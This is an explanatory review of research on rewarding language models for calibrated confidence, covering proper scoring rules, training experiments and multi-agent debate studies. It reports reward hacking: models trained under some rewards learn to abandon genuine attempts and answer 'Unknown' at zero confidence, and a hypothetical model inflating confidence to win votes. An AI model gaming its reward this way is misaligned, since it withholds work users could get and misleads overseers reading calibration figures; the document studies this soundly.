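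A reward that is already proper can be tested at a confidence close to zero, where a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one. The gap only widens as confidence rises, so higher confidences don't need checking. Under Damani and colleagues' reward, both answers earn 0 at zero confidence, so it just passes. If the Brier penalty is doubled, a right answer at zero confidence earns −1 and a wrong one still earns 0, so the reward fails.

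Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly. It can try its best and state 30%, or write nonsense and state a confidence close to 0%. The second option earns about 0 under every reward in the table.

| Reward | Average for trying and stating 30% | Nonsense pays better if the chance of being right is below |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.30 | never |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 0.09 | never |
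| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | −0.12 | 50% |
| Correctness plus log score | −0.31 | 65% |
| Correctness plus 0.19 × log score | 0.18 | about 1% |
| Brier score alone | −0.21 | 100% |
| Log score alone | −0.61 | 100% |

With the single penalty, the model's expected loss from the Brier term is 0.21, because even a correct 30% leaves uncertainty, and its expected gain from the chance of being right is 0.30. Doubling the penalty raises the expected loss to 0.42, which is more than the gain, so a genuine attempt now lowers the model's expected score. The doubled penalty is still proper, and 30% is still the best number to state for a genuine attempt.

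Damani and colleagues had already shown that the log score is unsafe in this role because its penalty has no upper limit, whereas a bounded proper score is safe if the reward for correctness is large enough. Tan and colleagues found that a log score can work in practice if it has a small weight and the model cannot state a confidence of 0% or 100%. They chose the weight of 0.19 in the table, which is 1/ln 202, to fit the lowest confidence their model could state, about 0.5%.

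They also show that every non-hackable reward can be built from the quizzes of Kalai and colleagues, plus fixed amounts for right and wrong answers. Suppose a model faces many such quizzes at once, each with a different threshold, and its stated confidence determines which ones it answers. If it states 70%, it answers every quiz with a threshold below 70% and skips the others. If 70% is its true chance of being right, it gains on average from each quiz it answers. Overstating its confidence would make it answer quizzes on which it loses on average, and understating it would make it skip some on which it would gain. Weighting each quiz with threshold t by 2(1 − t) produces exactly the reward used by Damani and colleagues.

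### What the trained models did

Tan and colleagues trained a version of Qwen 2.5 with about 3 billion parameters separately under each reward. BigMath and DeepMath-103K are collections of mathematics problems. HotpotQA-Modified is HotpotQA with two source paragraphs removed at random, and its hard questions often lack the facts needed to answer them. The table shows the percentage of right answers.

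| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, hard | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3 | 41.9 | 62.7 | 21.0 | 65.7 |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 31.2 | 39.8 | 63.2 | 20.3 | 65.0 |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 31.9 | **0.0** | 53.0 | **9.6** | 65.1 |
| Correctness plus log score | 27.5 | **0.0** | 20.2 | **2.0** | 64.7 |
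| Correctness plus 0.19 × log score | 31.4 | 42.6 | 62.7 | 20.9 | 65.4 |
| Brier score alone | **0.0** | **0.0** | **0.0** | **0.0** | **0.0** |
| Log score alone | **0.0** | **0.0** | **0.0** | **0.0** | **0.0** |

When the reward was a Brier or log score alone, the models stopped giving right answers almost entirely, even on easy questions. This fits the theory, since a nonsense answer then earns a higher expected reward than a real attempt unless the attempt is certain to be right. Under the doubled penalty, compared with training on correctness alone, accuracy on HotpotQA-Modified fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. By the end of training, some responses read "Unknown", with a stated confidence of 0. Tan and colleagues warn that developers could miss this problem if overall accuracy rose during training.

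A confidence of 0 for "Unknown" is correct, so these models were not misreporting in the usual sense. Their stated confidence matched their accuracy, but only because they answered "Unknown" to questions they could sometimes have got right. A user who looked only at the calibration figures would not notice this.

The theory does not explain where giving up occurred. Under the doubled penalty, giving up scores better than answering when the chance of being right is below 50%, yet the model kept its accuracy on hard BigMath questions, where it was right about a third of the time. On DeepMath, accuracy collapsed even on easy questions, which the model trained on correctness answered correctly 53% of the time. Tan and colleagues leave this variation to future work. One possible reason is that training can reinforce only outputs that a model produces, so a model that never happens to write "Unknown"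 will not learn that doing so can raise its score.

A non-hackable reward gives a model no reason to answer wrongly, but it doesn't guarantee good answers either. One such reward equals the stated confidence q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. Training with it gave 29.2% accuracy on hard DeepMath questions, compared with 41.9% when training rewarded correctness alone. Tan and colleagues describe the accuracies under non-hackable rewards as largely similar to those for correctness alone, which is fair for most of their results but not for this one.

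Tan and colleagues also trained Qwen 3 (4B) and a small version of Gemma 4 on fewer datasets, and the results largely matched the theory. All three models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones. A more capable model would have a better than even chance of being right on more questions, so a doubled penalty would less often give it an incentive to game its score, but it might also find the loophole sooner. These experiments can't show which effect would be larger.

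### Proper rewards with uneven penalties

Even a safe reward can leave a model somewhat overconfident or underconfident. Suppose the true chance is 70%. With the single Brier penalty, stating either 90% or 50% lowers the average reward by 0.04. With the reward that gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, stating 90% lowers the average by 0.13, but stating 50% lowers it by only 0.05. Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that penalize underconfidence more, including one under which stating 90% lowers the average by 0.018 and stating 50% lowers it by 0.024.

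In the experiments, models generally became less overconfident as the rewards penalised overconfidence more heavily. The main exception was Qwen 3 on DeepMath, where many responses were in the wrong format.

A model that maximises its average reward has no incentive to misstate its confidence under a proper reward, even if it is unsure of its own chance of being right. If it thinks its chance is equally likely to be 60% or 80%, its overall chance is 70%, and any proper reward makes 70% the best report. Tan and colleagues' explanation, that an unsure model has an incentive to err in the direction that loses less reward, therefore isn't quite right for such a model. The bias must come from imperfect learning. A training run that never quite reaches the best report may settle where errors lose the least reward. The same could happen to human forecasters who learn from their scores, but not to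 a forecaster who works out the best report from the formula.

### Rewarding confidence itself

A developer without an answer key might use a model's own confidence as its reward. If the reward is simply the stated number, the model gets the highest reward by always stating 100%, and a wrong answer is rewarded as much as a right one. This breaks the first two of Tan and colleagues' conditions.

A small bonus for higher stated confidence does less harm. If a developer adds b × q to Damani and colleagues' reward, where q is the stated confidence, the best report is b/2 above the true chance, as it was for the forecaster with an outside reward in the first section.

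Such a bonus could arise by accident if human raters preferred answers that sounded confident. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) cites research in which models became less well calibrated after they were trained on human preferences. Such a bonus would have this effect, but worse calibration alone does not show that the raters rewarded confidence.

Developers can also measure confidence without asking for it, from the probability that a model assigns to the words of its answer. Damani and colleagues tested this on the model they had trained for correctness. On HotpotQA, the probability distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than any other method they tried, but its calibration error was 0.36. They explain that the model usually settles on an answer while reasoning, so it then gives the words of its final answer a probability close to 1, whether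 or not they are right. They used this probability only for measurement. If it were used as the reward, a model could raise it by settling on an answer sooner.

### Debates without a reward for confidence

Language models also state very high confidence when they debate each other, which can look like advisers exaggerating to win a client. Prasad and Nguyen ran 60 debates between ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, which newer models have since replaced. After each of three speeches, each model privately stated its chance of winning. Only one side can win, so the average should be 50%, but it was 72.9% after the first speech and 83.3% after the last. In 61.7% of debates, both sides finally put their chance of winning at 75% or more.

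The models were not rewarded for these numbers in training. The instructions described the numbers as bets in dollars, but no model won or lost anything, so the result is evidence of miscalibration and not of gaming. Models were still overconfident when they debated copies of themselves. Even when the instructions said that the chance of winning was exactly 50%, average confidence rose from 50% to 57.1% by the end of the debate.

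Some debates between copies came closer to testing strategy, because each side could see the other's bets and so could bluff. Average confidence after the first speech was 63.5% with public bets and 64.1% with private ones, and it rose by similar amounts afterwards. Human advisers in Van Zant's experiments stated more confidence in public when looking competent mattered. The models did not, but they also had nothing to gain from doing so.

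Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, studied teams of ten identical models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered a hard mathematics or science question, stated its confidence, and then saw the answers, confidence and reasoning of up to nine others before answering again. Models adopted the team's most common answer up to 85.5% of the time in some settings. The final vote sometimes rejected a right answer that a member had already given, and this happened on up to 32.3% of questions. Debate was no more accurate than letting each model revise its answer alone, and it required processing two to three times as much text.

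Here too, nobody rewarded the models for their stated confidence or for winning others over, and the final vote ignored confidence. Agreement among ten copies of a model is weak evidence, because the copies tend to make the same mistakes and also read each other's reasoning.

Long tasks raise a similar difficulty for a single model. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The models' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the number of steps taken. Averaging over all the steps could also hide overconfidence late in a task. These results again show miscalibration, and they suggest that rewarding calibrated answers to single questions might not be enough for longer work.

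### Confidence as a weight in a vote

A system that combines several models' answers can give more weight to confident ones. Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, tested ways to do this with pairs of open models. If two models independently give the same answer with 80% confidence each, one of their formulas puts the combined confidence at

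(0.8 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2)

or 94%. The two models had read each other's reasoning, though, so they were partly repeating the same evidence, and the combined figures were too high. Elahi and colleagues corrected this with a discount fitted to separate data. A discount of three quarters, for example, would reduce 94% to 89%. The overconfidence came from the formula's assumption of independence, not from any reward, since the models received none.

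If developers trained models to win the vote, the same system would strongly reward exaggerated confidence. In another of Elahi and colleagues' methods, each answer gets votes in proportion to the log-odds of its confidence, ln(q/(1 − q)). An answer at 80% confidence gets 1.39 votes, and one at 99% gets 4.60. If all the models have the same weight, one model at 99% outvotes three at 80% that agree on another answer. The system first adjusts each model's confidence to match its past accuracy, which would correct a steady exaggeration. But it fits that adjustment only once, so a model that later learned to exaggerate would gain votes until someone refitted the adjustment.

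In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained debating models on their stated confidence. Each model stated a number from 0 to 10, and its reward combined the correctness of its answer with a log score for its confidence. The models also learned to take each other's stated confidence into account. Combined with a method for starting debates from more varied answers, this training beat ordinary debate and majority voting on six sets of questions.

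Tan and colleagues' test also applies to this reward. If the log score had the same weight as correctness, a model would earn a higher reward by giving up whenever its chance of being right was below 65%, so the weight on confidence needs to be small. Zhu and colleagues avoid a different problem by rewarding each model when its own answer is right, not when the others adopt it. A model that persuades the group by falsely stating 100% confidence gains nothing from their agreement and receives the full penalty for its own mistake.
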